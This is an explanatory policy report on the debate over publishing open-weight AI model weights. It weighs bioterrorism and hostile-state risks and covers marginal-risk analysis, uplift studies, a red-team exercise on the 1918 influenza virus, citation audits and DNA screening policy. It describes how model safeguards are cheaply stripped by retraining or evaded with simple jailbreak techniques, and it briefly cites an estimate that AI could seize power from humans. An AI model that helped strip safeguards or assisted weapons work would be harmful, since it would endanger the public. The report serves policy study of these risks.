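# Terrorists and Hostile States as Threats in the Debate over Open-Weight AI Models

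## What publishing a model's weights changes, and for whom

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight AI model, the numbers set during its training. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model in private and alter it. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have disagreed over whether developers should publish the weights of their most powerful models.

Critics who want developers to withhold model weights have had two different adversaries in mind. The bioterrorism argument is that small groups or individuals could use published weights to make biological weapons. The appropriation argument is that a hostile state, in practice usually China, would use them to strengthen its military or its AI industry. Both arguments start from the same technical facts about what a developer gives up by publishing.

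### Open and closed models

A language model turns a prompt into a reply through a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers that determine the result. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous number of examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open models in 2024 under an order from President Biden, points out that a model's design, training data and training methods also affect how well it performs. But anyone who has the weights can use the model without repeating the costly training that produced them.

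The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests through a website or a programming interface and get answers, but they never get a copy of the model.

Open-weight models differ from open-source ones, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that rebuilding a model from scratch requires its training code and data, which most developers withhold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

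Publishing a model's weights has benefits for users. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 study: users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to a particular job, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw.

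### What the developer gives up

That last benefit is also the problem, because a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, update their copies, or recall the model.

The company behind a closed model can scan requests for signs of misuse and ban the people who send them. A downloaded copy runs on the user's machine or a rented one, where the developer can't see how it is used. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to value this privacy, as NTIA notes, but it protects malicious users equally well.

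When someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from giving dangerous help), the company can close the gap for every user at once, but it can't update copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. For example, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking tasks without resistance, as the technology site The Decoder reported. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of the next version. This did not change the copies of Kimi K3 already on other people's computers.

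Recalling a published model fails for a similar reason. A hosting site can delete a file, but anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut down. Licences that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce. NTIA thinks legal takedowns may work to some extent for very large models, because their users tend to depend on commercial data centres.

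A model's safeguards mostly do not survive the publication of its weights. Some of a closed model's protection comes from separate filters that check its inputs and outputs, and anyone who downloads a model can leave these off. The rest is in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo this, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Reversing it takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. Özcan and colleagues note that a user can even weaken a model's refusals by accident while training it for a harmless purpose.

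People often don't need to retrain an open-weight model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, though Anthropic competes with Zhipu. Users also find prompts that defeat closed models' safeguards, but the developer of a closed model can then try to fix the weakness.

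Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, as Moonshot says it did with hacking, is in principle harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge.

### Marginal risk

A person who could use a published model to do harm might have got the same help from a search engine, so the model's potential for harm does not settle whether its developer should have withheld it. Most participants in the debate therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other sources such as the internet already pose.

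The answer depends heavily on which of these one compares against. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 amateurs attempt some harmful task. Using web searches, 10 succeed. With a safeguarded closed model 14 succeed, with the best open-weight model already in circulation 20, and with a new model that a company proposes to publish, 22. The new release adds twelve successes compared with the internet, eight compared with closed models and only two compared with existing open models. (Researchers call the first of these figures uplift: how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had.)

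NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it passes all three comparisons, which in this example leaves two successes out of 22. This strict test makes sense for judging a restriction on new releases, since no restriction can retrieve models already released. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so ten releases could each add a tolerable two successes and together add twenty. NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

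The risk that an open release appears to add also depends on how well safeguards on closed models work. The release looks worse if those safeguards keep most amateurs from getting help, and almost harmless if they fail so often that amateurs can already get similar help from closed models. People who disagree about open models may therefore disagree partly about how effective closed-model safeguards are.

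The effects of publishing a model's weights are harder to measure before release because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

### The two adversaries

A release makes the same file available to everyone, but how much each recipient gains depends on what they could have obtained without it. The table compares typical cases. A small hostile state or a wealthy criminal organisation would fall between the columns.

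| | Terrorist group or lone attacker | Major hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Can buy or rent modest hardware | Has data centres and a national budget |
| Skill | Few specialists, often none | Large numbers of scientists and engineers |
| Training a leading model | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Stealing a closed model's weights | Unlikely to succeed | Plausible, through its intelligence services |
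| Number | Many possible attackers, mostly unknown | A handful, all known |
| Deterrence | Weak, since an attacker may expect to die or stay hidden | Stronger, since a government has territory and an economy to lose |

The gap in training ability is very large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, a model it published in January 2026. A single high-end AI chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 460 years to do that much work, and ten thousand would take about 17 days. This comparison understates the gap because it leaves out failed experiments, data and staff.

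China can build capable models itself. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count of 35 significant AI models from China in 2025, against 59 from the United States, and observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Publishing a model's weights can therefore give terrorists something they could not otherwise get, while it saves a state like China time and money, and how much it saves depends on how good the state's own models are.

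Running a model is much cheaper than training one, but it can still be expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the company's newest model in the "3T" class, which means roughly three trillion weights. That is far too many for a home computer, so a small group would have to rent hardware to run it. For any given level of ability, though, this obstacle doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year.

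Terrorists and hostile states also differ in number and in how easily they can be deterred. If thousands of people might attempt an attack, a policy that stops nearly all of them can still fail because of one, and nobody can threaten or bargain with unidentified attackers. Governments can watch a few rival states and negotiate with them. But deterrence works on visible acts such as an attack. It does little to stop a state from using a downloaded model to plan logistics or analyse intelligence, because outsiders might never notice and nobody would retaliate if they did.

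### The main releases and the present lag

Meta began the series of major releases with Llama in February 2023. It intended the weights for approved researchers, but they leaked online within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after testing whether further training could make it dangerous in biology. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026, and Moonshot said it would release the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The most recent releases are Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, and Ergo, an American model that Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

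How much risk open-weight models add depends on how close they come to the best closed models. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks, which involve the skills used to attack computer systems, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model must carry out an entire attack on a simulated network by itself. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

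Epoch AI's latest cyber figure, from October 2026, is at the upper end of that range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3, a newer model than the one AISI tested, with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap across all abilities is shorter, at an average of four months for January to May 2026 according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes that as slightly wider than in October 2025. Open models seem to be staying some months behind, with no steady trend towards closing the gap.

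The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model on the same index, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare published weights with closed models available to the public, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

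A lead of even a few months can help defenders. Anthropic at first gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, the same researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks.

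There is no comparable figure here for biology, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The evidence on safeguards is a little more direct. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

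## The argument that open weights would help bioterrorists

A model that answers sensitive questions about biology is dangerous only if someone would use the answers to kill people and could not have managed without them. The bioterrorism argument has five premises:

1. Some people want to kill on a very large scale.
2. Most of them lack the expertise to make a biological weapon.
3. A sufficiently capable model can supply that expertise.
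4. Safeguards on published weights do not last, so the model will supply it to anyone who asks.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

If all five hold, developers should keep the weights of such a model private, at least until defences against biological attack improve. The argument does not apply to weaker models, and the people who first made it in 2023 accepted that that year's open models were probably safe enough to publish.

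### The premises

The argument requires only that a few people want to cause mass casualties. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but it failed because it did not have enough skill. It then released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skill to assemble an influenza virus in a laboratory. Presumably almost none of them wants to start a pandemic. The worry is that a model would give many more people this ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if able to. Among 30,000 skilled people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there is probably none. If a model gave the same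 ability to 3 million people, the expected number would be three.

Whether a model can do this depends on what kind of expertise is missing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps towards a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that Google and textbooks don't contain. He expected models to fill those gaps. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of its 2024 report on open models, says that information may not be the highest barrier, because an attacker still needs equipment and laboratory skill to produce the pathogen. If production is the main obstacle, a model that explains biology well could still help an amateur very little.

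The claim about safeguards has firmer support. Gopal and colleagues put the computing cost of training Llama-2-70B, the largest open-weight model of its day, at about $5 million. Removing its refusals cost $200. Users published uncensored versions of a smaller Llama 2 model within two days of its release.

Published weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of closed models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who used open models to develop a method of defeating refusals, which then worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

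*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, describes a test of filtering the training data, the main alternative to refusal training. Researchers removed texts on biological risks before training, and the resulting models did little better than guessing on questions about those risks. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material, they did much worse than unfiltered models. But the models could use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood a combination of further training and supplied documents. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many.

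A determined user may also train a model on data that its developer left out. NTIA cites Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on proteins from adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans and are common in gene therapy.

Besides the practical difficulties of recalling a released model, Seger and colleagues point out that users may not want to update it. People install ordinary software updates because the new version works better or protects them from harm. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so even users with harmless purposes may prefer the old copy, and an attacker certainly would.

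### The case as people made it in 2023

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could help with the harder steps of making a biological weapon. It found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Attackers might build such a model, steal one, or adapt an open one.

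Amodei described the findings only in outline and offered private briefings for the rest, so senators had to take much of this on trust. Withholding details is defensible when they could help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking the findings. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in restrictions on open ones.

In the discussion that followed, Amodei was more cautious about open models, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. He thought small and medium-sized open models might do more good than harm, and called the risks from those already released "relatively limited". He objected to continuing on the same path with larger models, which their developers could not control once released. He wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve that problem.

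The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed. Bengio repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow nuclear bombs to be open source if they were software. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and thought the seller should bear some of the liability for a bomb. Both comparisons depend on the disputed assumption that the model is a decisive ingredient in a weapon. They also leave out the benefits, since millions of people have an everyday use for a language model but not for enriched uranium.

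Seger and colleagues, most of them at research institutes concerned with AI policy, gave the argument its fullest early statement that autumn. They granted that openness had done far more good than harm for most software and for most AI up to then. One reason is that publishing code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws, a fix tends to solve the problem completely, and automatic updates spread the fix quickly.

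They doubted that this would carry over to highly capable models, and drew on an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to explain why. Publication favours attackers when they could not easily have got the same knowledge elsewhere and are able to use it, and defenders when many people will work on solutions that are effective and easy to spread. Solutions for AI models tend to be less effective and harder to spread, because researchers don't understand the models' inner workings well enough to repair them reliably, and some kinds of misuse call for changes in society rather than in software. Defence is even harder in biology. As Gopal and colleagues point out, variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year to develop and distribute.

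Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ from model to model. They recommended that developers assess each model before release, including what it could do after hostile retraining. For the riskiest models, they preferred staged release or supervised access for researchers and auditors.

### The 1918 influenza exercise

Gopal and colleagues tried to test the argument. They gathered 17 people in the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose it because it killed at least 50 million people but would probably not spread today, as most people have some immunity from exposure to its descendants.

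Each participant had one to three hours with two versions of Llama-2-70B, one with Meta's safeguards and one without, and could also search the web. The researchers told participants to state their malicious purpose openly in every request, because Llama 2's safeguards were easy to fool and the researchers wanted to imitate a future model whose safeguards worked perfectly. If the safeguarded version reliably refused openly malicious requests, it could stand in for a model that reliably refused disguised ones.

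The safeguarded version almost always refused to help, while the uncensored version nearly always tried. No participant found all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. False answers wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who could recognise those answers, extracted all the key information for one route from the uncensored model in under an hour. They had also spent about $20 on training this version further on virology papers, but the extra training made no noticeable difference. That counts against the idea that an amateur can cheaply turn a general model into an expert one, at least with a model of that generation.

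The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it shows what removing the safeguards changed, but not how much the uncensored model added to a web search, which is the uplift that matters most for the argument. No one attempted laboratory work either. Later trials have addressed both gaps. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that people use language models for things they could look up because it is easier, and that ease affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but an exercise with 17 volunteers playing terrorists can't establish how strongly ease affects would-be attackers. In 2024 NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, offered uplift for such weapons beyond information on the internet.

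Gopal and colleagues proposed holding developers liable for any catastrophe that results from publishing a model's weights or failing to protect them from theft, even if someone else removed the safeguards. Developers would have to carry insurance, as owners of nuclear power plants do. Insurers would charge more for models that are more capable in biology, so developers would have a reason to commission good tests.

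### Estimating the expected deaths

If a release makes a pandemic slightly more likely, the expected harm depends on the size of the increase. In 2025 a writer on AI safety tried to estimate this for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The writer compared their release with a world in which such models existed only in closed form, behind good safeguards.

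COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. If open release raises the chance of a pandemic that deadly by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would cause an expected 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000, deaths a year. At $10 million a life, which is in the range governments use to evaluate safety rules, the expected cost is $300 billion a year. These figures are averages based on one additional pandemic every thousand years, so in nearly every year the added risk would kill nobody.

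The total rises in proportion to the probability:

| Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Cost at $1 million a life | Cost at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 0.33% | about 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion | $3 trillion |

The writer's own estimate was about 100,000 deaths a year. That figure requires either a probability of about 0.33% or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, and the writer put the added chance "somewhat" above 0.1%. To outweigh that many deaths, publishing the weights would have to add between 0.1% and 1% to economic output, beyond the gains from offering the same model in closed form. The writer doubted that it would. But if the true probability were 0.01%, a benefit of $30 billion a year would be enough even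 at the higher value of a life.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, and there is no record of past AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate it. The writer believed that experts would give similar figures but called the estimate very uncertain. In the discussion that followed, one reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another noted that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them, which suggests that very few people are trying to kill as many as possible. The writer agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few barely competent attempts would justify the estimate. A widely reported attack might also inspire imitators, as mass shootings in the United States have.

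The risk that a model adds depends on how often terrorists make a serious attempt to cause a pandemic and how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success. To use invented numbers, if there is one attempt every five years and the model raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, the added risk is 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.1% a year. Someone who expects one attempt every fifty years gets 0.01% for the same model. Two people can therefore agree about what a model can do and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the harm, because they disagree about how often terrorists will make an attempt.

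The writer did not conclude that people worried about AI should oppose such releases. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The writer put the chance that AI systems seize power from humans at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. A release that reduced that number by 0.01% would save 160,000 expected lives, more than the added pandemic risk would be expected to kill in a year.

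With stakes that large, a tiny assumed benefit can outweigh almost any harm, and nobody can measure whether the benefit is one part in ten thousand or zero. It could be negative, since open weights may also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. The writer was too unsure to campaign for release either, and described it as accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

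### What developers did about it

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new closed model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons. The safeguards included filters that check conversations for requests for such help and tighter security against theft of the weights. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

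Anthropic's decision came 22 months after Amodei's testimony, close to the date he had forecast. This only weakly confirms the forecast, because the same company made it and judged whether it had come true, and because "could not rule out" is a much lower bar than showing that a model fills in every missing step. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He also thought much more drastic government action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone yet had.

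Both companies were protecting models they had never meant to publish. Meta's case is more revealing because Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights. In 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, available only through its own products. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. Before safeguards, Meta rated chemical and biological risk as high, and cyberattacks and loss of human control as moderate or lower.

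Meta cleared the model for launch because of protections that depend on keeping the weights private. Its deployed system refused 98% of requests in one test of dangerous biology questions, and Meta monitored users' behaviour over time for signs of a threat. The assessment left out malicious retraining because Meta assumed that attackers would not have the weights. It therefore gave no grounds for thinking an open release would be safe.

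Meta's testing of Muse Spark didn't show that an open release would add much danger, either. On Meta's test of practical obstacles to a biological attack, Muse Spark scored 50.0, while one of three unnamed open models scored 56.3. Muse Spark beat that model on the equivalent chemical test, 66.7 to 53.3. Meta's threshold for high risk was whether a deployment could contribute substantially to an attack, and a model can meet that threshold while adding little to what attackers can already download.

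Concern about bioterrorists had counted against publishing Muse Spark's weights, but within months Meta was planning to release those of a later version. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that the company announced in August that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models to compete with China.

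PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the weights came out on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that can run on a high-end desktop computer, so a small group could use it without renting hardware. Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons.

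## How open-weights advocates answer the bioterrorism argument

Advocates of open weights generally accept that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the distinctive properties of open models. The dispute is over whether a model gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, and whether withholding weights is a sensible way to stop them.

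### The missing comparison

Kapoor and colleagues argue that studies of misuse reach opposite conclusions partly because each one covers a different part of the problem. They propose a six-step framework adapted from computer security and apply it to one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For biosecurity, they chose the 2023 exercise in which Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to play terrorists.

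| Step | What an analysis should establish | What the exercise provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: untrained individuals obtaining a pandemic virus |
| 2. Existing risk | How large the risk is without open models | Nothing |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents the harm | Partial: scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on materials |
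| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to other sources | Nothing: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence that closed models' safeguards hold |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could adapt to the new risk | Proposals for liability and insurance, with no evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Nothing |

Some of Kapoor's co-authors work at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models, but the framework does not automatically favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, which users of open image models were already making in large numbers.

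Open-weights advocates point out that the information Gopal's volunteers sought was already on the internet. They also cite two early trials in which language models gave no significant advantage over a web search.

Critics of open release can reply that a gap in the evidence doesn't show that a model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion, and that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. Another problem is that the evidence needed for the framework's fourth step may not exist until after a model is released, as NTIA conceded.

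Developers could supply some of the missing evidence before publishing a model by removing its refusals and comparing volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only the internet. The harder disagreement is over inconclusive results, which advocates tend to treat as permission to publish and critics treat as a reason to wait, because a release can't be undone.

### An audit of the citations

Policy papers on open models often cite other work to support the claim that AI could help bioterrorists. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation on biological risk they could find in the paper by Seger and colleagues, the fullest early case for caution. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops attackers.

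Some citations gave only background on AI in chemistry, and others were to statements by AI companies. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's documentation for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the only relevant passage 1a3orn found concerned compounds already described online. Anthropic's statements were the best evidence among them, but the company had published only the conclusions of more than 150 hours of expert testing. Outsiders could not tell how large the effect was or whether the experts had spent as long searching the web as they had testing the model.

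That left two research papers. One was an overview with no experiments, and it left open whether chatbots teach dangerous biology better than search engines do. The other described an experiment in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. No group tried the same task with a search engine. The overview cited this experiment, and so did a policy statement that Seger and colleagues had used, so several apparently separate sources depended on the same experiment.

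1a3orn also examined Gopal's exercise, which had the same gap. A revised version added the finding that $20 of extra training on virology papers made no noticeable difference. The researchers reported no experiment comparing the model with and without that training, so the finding is weak evidence that such training doesn't work.

Open Philanthropy funded much of this research and had given millions of dollars to groups worried about AI. 1a3orn suggested that it had either overlooked the missing control groups or got the conclusions it wanted. A reader who worked for another organisation it supported could recall only one time it had asked them to work on anything specific. 1a3orn had relied on a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to biological weapons, and another reader noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind that paper.

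One of Gopal's co-authors replied in the discussion below the essay, accepting that the exercise would have been much more rigorous with a group using only a search engine, and that it did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk. But the co-author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that they would act as cheap expert tutors as well as sources of facts. The co-author suggested that anyone who doubted this should be willing to bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years.

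Other readers pointed out that Seger and colleagues had explicitly said they were not claiming that existing models were too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an argument about future models needs its own reasons, which an experiment on current models does not provide. Before good search engines existed, a critic could have used the same reasoning about "ease" to demand a ban on them.

The audit shows that the 2023 evidence was poor, which both sides largely accepted, but it can't show that the forecast was wrong. 1a3orn's own position on this was awkward, because 1a3orn suggested in the essay that open models might speed up cures for cancer, and agreed in the discussion that models able to do that would also be more likely to help with weapons.

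The forecast about knowledge has held up well. In June 2026 a group that included advocates and critics of open models wrote that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The group called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", because answering questions well is not the same as enabling an attack.

### Skill, materials and intent

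Many biologists doubt that better answers from a chatbot would help an amateur much. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, a reader with a degree in molecular biology compared the problem to making a bomb, where knowing the method does not make someone able to carry it out safely. The reader argued that a would-be attacker would learn more from an undergraduate course, which also provides equipment and supervised practice. Anyone able to follow long, exacting instructions from a chatbot could probably have found them without one. The reader was more worried about people who already have training and laboratory access and lack only the knowledge and the motive.

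Few people have both the intent and the ability to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the typical American mass shooter is a man in his thirties with no special expertise or resources. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular fears, and recommended studying every step from the initial idea to the release of a biological agent.

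Both sides can use Aum Shinrikyo's failure as evidence. According to the overview that 1a3orn audited, one explanation is that the cult's chief scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood a basic point that ChatGPT explains readily. Critics of open weights can argue that even he lacked basic knowledge. Advocates can reply that if a well-funded group with a trained scientist failed, an amateur with a chatbot would surely do worse.

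1a3orn argued that if knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of the difficulty. This adds the obstacles together, but an attacker has to get past every one of them, so the chances multiply. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of learning what to do, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of making them work, which gives a 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, chance of success. A model that raises the first figure to 90% makes success nine times as likely, even though the laboratory work is as hard as before. If 95% of attackers could already learn what to do, even a perfect model would raise their chances by only about a twentieth. The proportional increase therefore depends on how many serious attackers would fail to learn what to do without the model, however hard the other steps are.

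Models may also help with the practical steps. Gopal's co-author recalled that beginners in a synthetic biology laboratory ask which method will show whether the last step worked, and seldom ask how to hold a pipette. A chatbot can increasingly answer the first question in place of a senior student. Community laboratories and outside contractors also make equipment easier to get, though many suppliers won't deliver to private homes.

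1a3orn's response is probably the advocates' strongest point. Such questions are innocent in themselves, and closed models answer them every day. If most of the help an attacker needs is ordinary laboratory advice, keeping weights private does little to withhold it. Critics of open weights have to show that the company behind a closed model can recognise a dangerous project from a series of harmless-looking questions. Gopal's co-author proposed combining safeguards with checks on customers' identities. It is uncertain how much this would achieve, and also how much practical help models give. Trials with novices in real laboratories measure that help directly.

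### Screening DNA orders

1a3orn noted that governments limit the spread of atomic bombs mainly by controlling uranium and do not censor physics textbooks. The nearest equivalent to uranium in biology is synthetic DNA, which researchers order online from specialist companies. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene because an order reveals what the customer wants and who they are. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order and report the buyer to the police. The institute counted fewer than 50 people in the world working on the problem full-time.

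On 4 June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, published an open letter to legislators it had helped organise, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Suppliers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got through. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily.

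The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did Alexandr Wang of Meta. So did Kapoor and one of his 2024 co-authors, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI. The biologist Kevin Esvelt also signed. He had worked on the student experiment that 1a3orn criticised, and he had called for developers to withhold the weights of future models. They could all sign because the letter contains no request about publishing weights, and its case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

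Self-interest may also have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that the AI executives were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create. The duties they proposed would fall on a different industry, and the DNA companies that already screen would benefit from a rule that binds their cheaper competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the risk of regulatory capture by industry among the main policy challenges.

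The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recipients of federal money for life sciences will have to buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that a government agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs the software has approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

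Current American screening policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out the kind of buyer the bioterrorism argument is about. Some suppliers will screen everyone anyway, but nothing requires them to. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and NTI hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. American law can't directly bind foreign suppliers, but Hopkins thinks it could influence them, because those that want American customers would have to meet American rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

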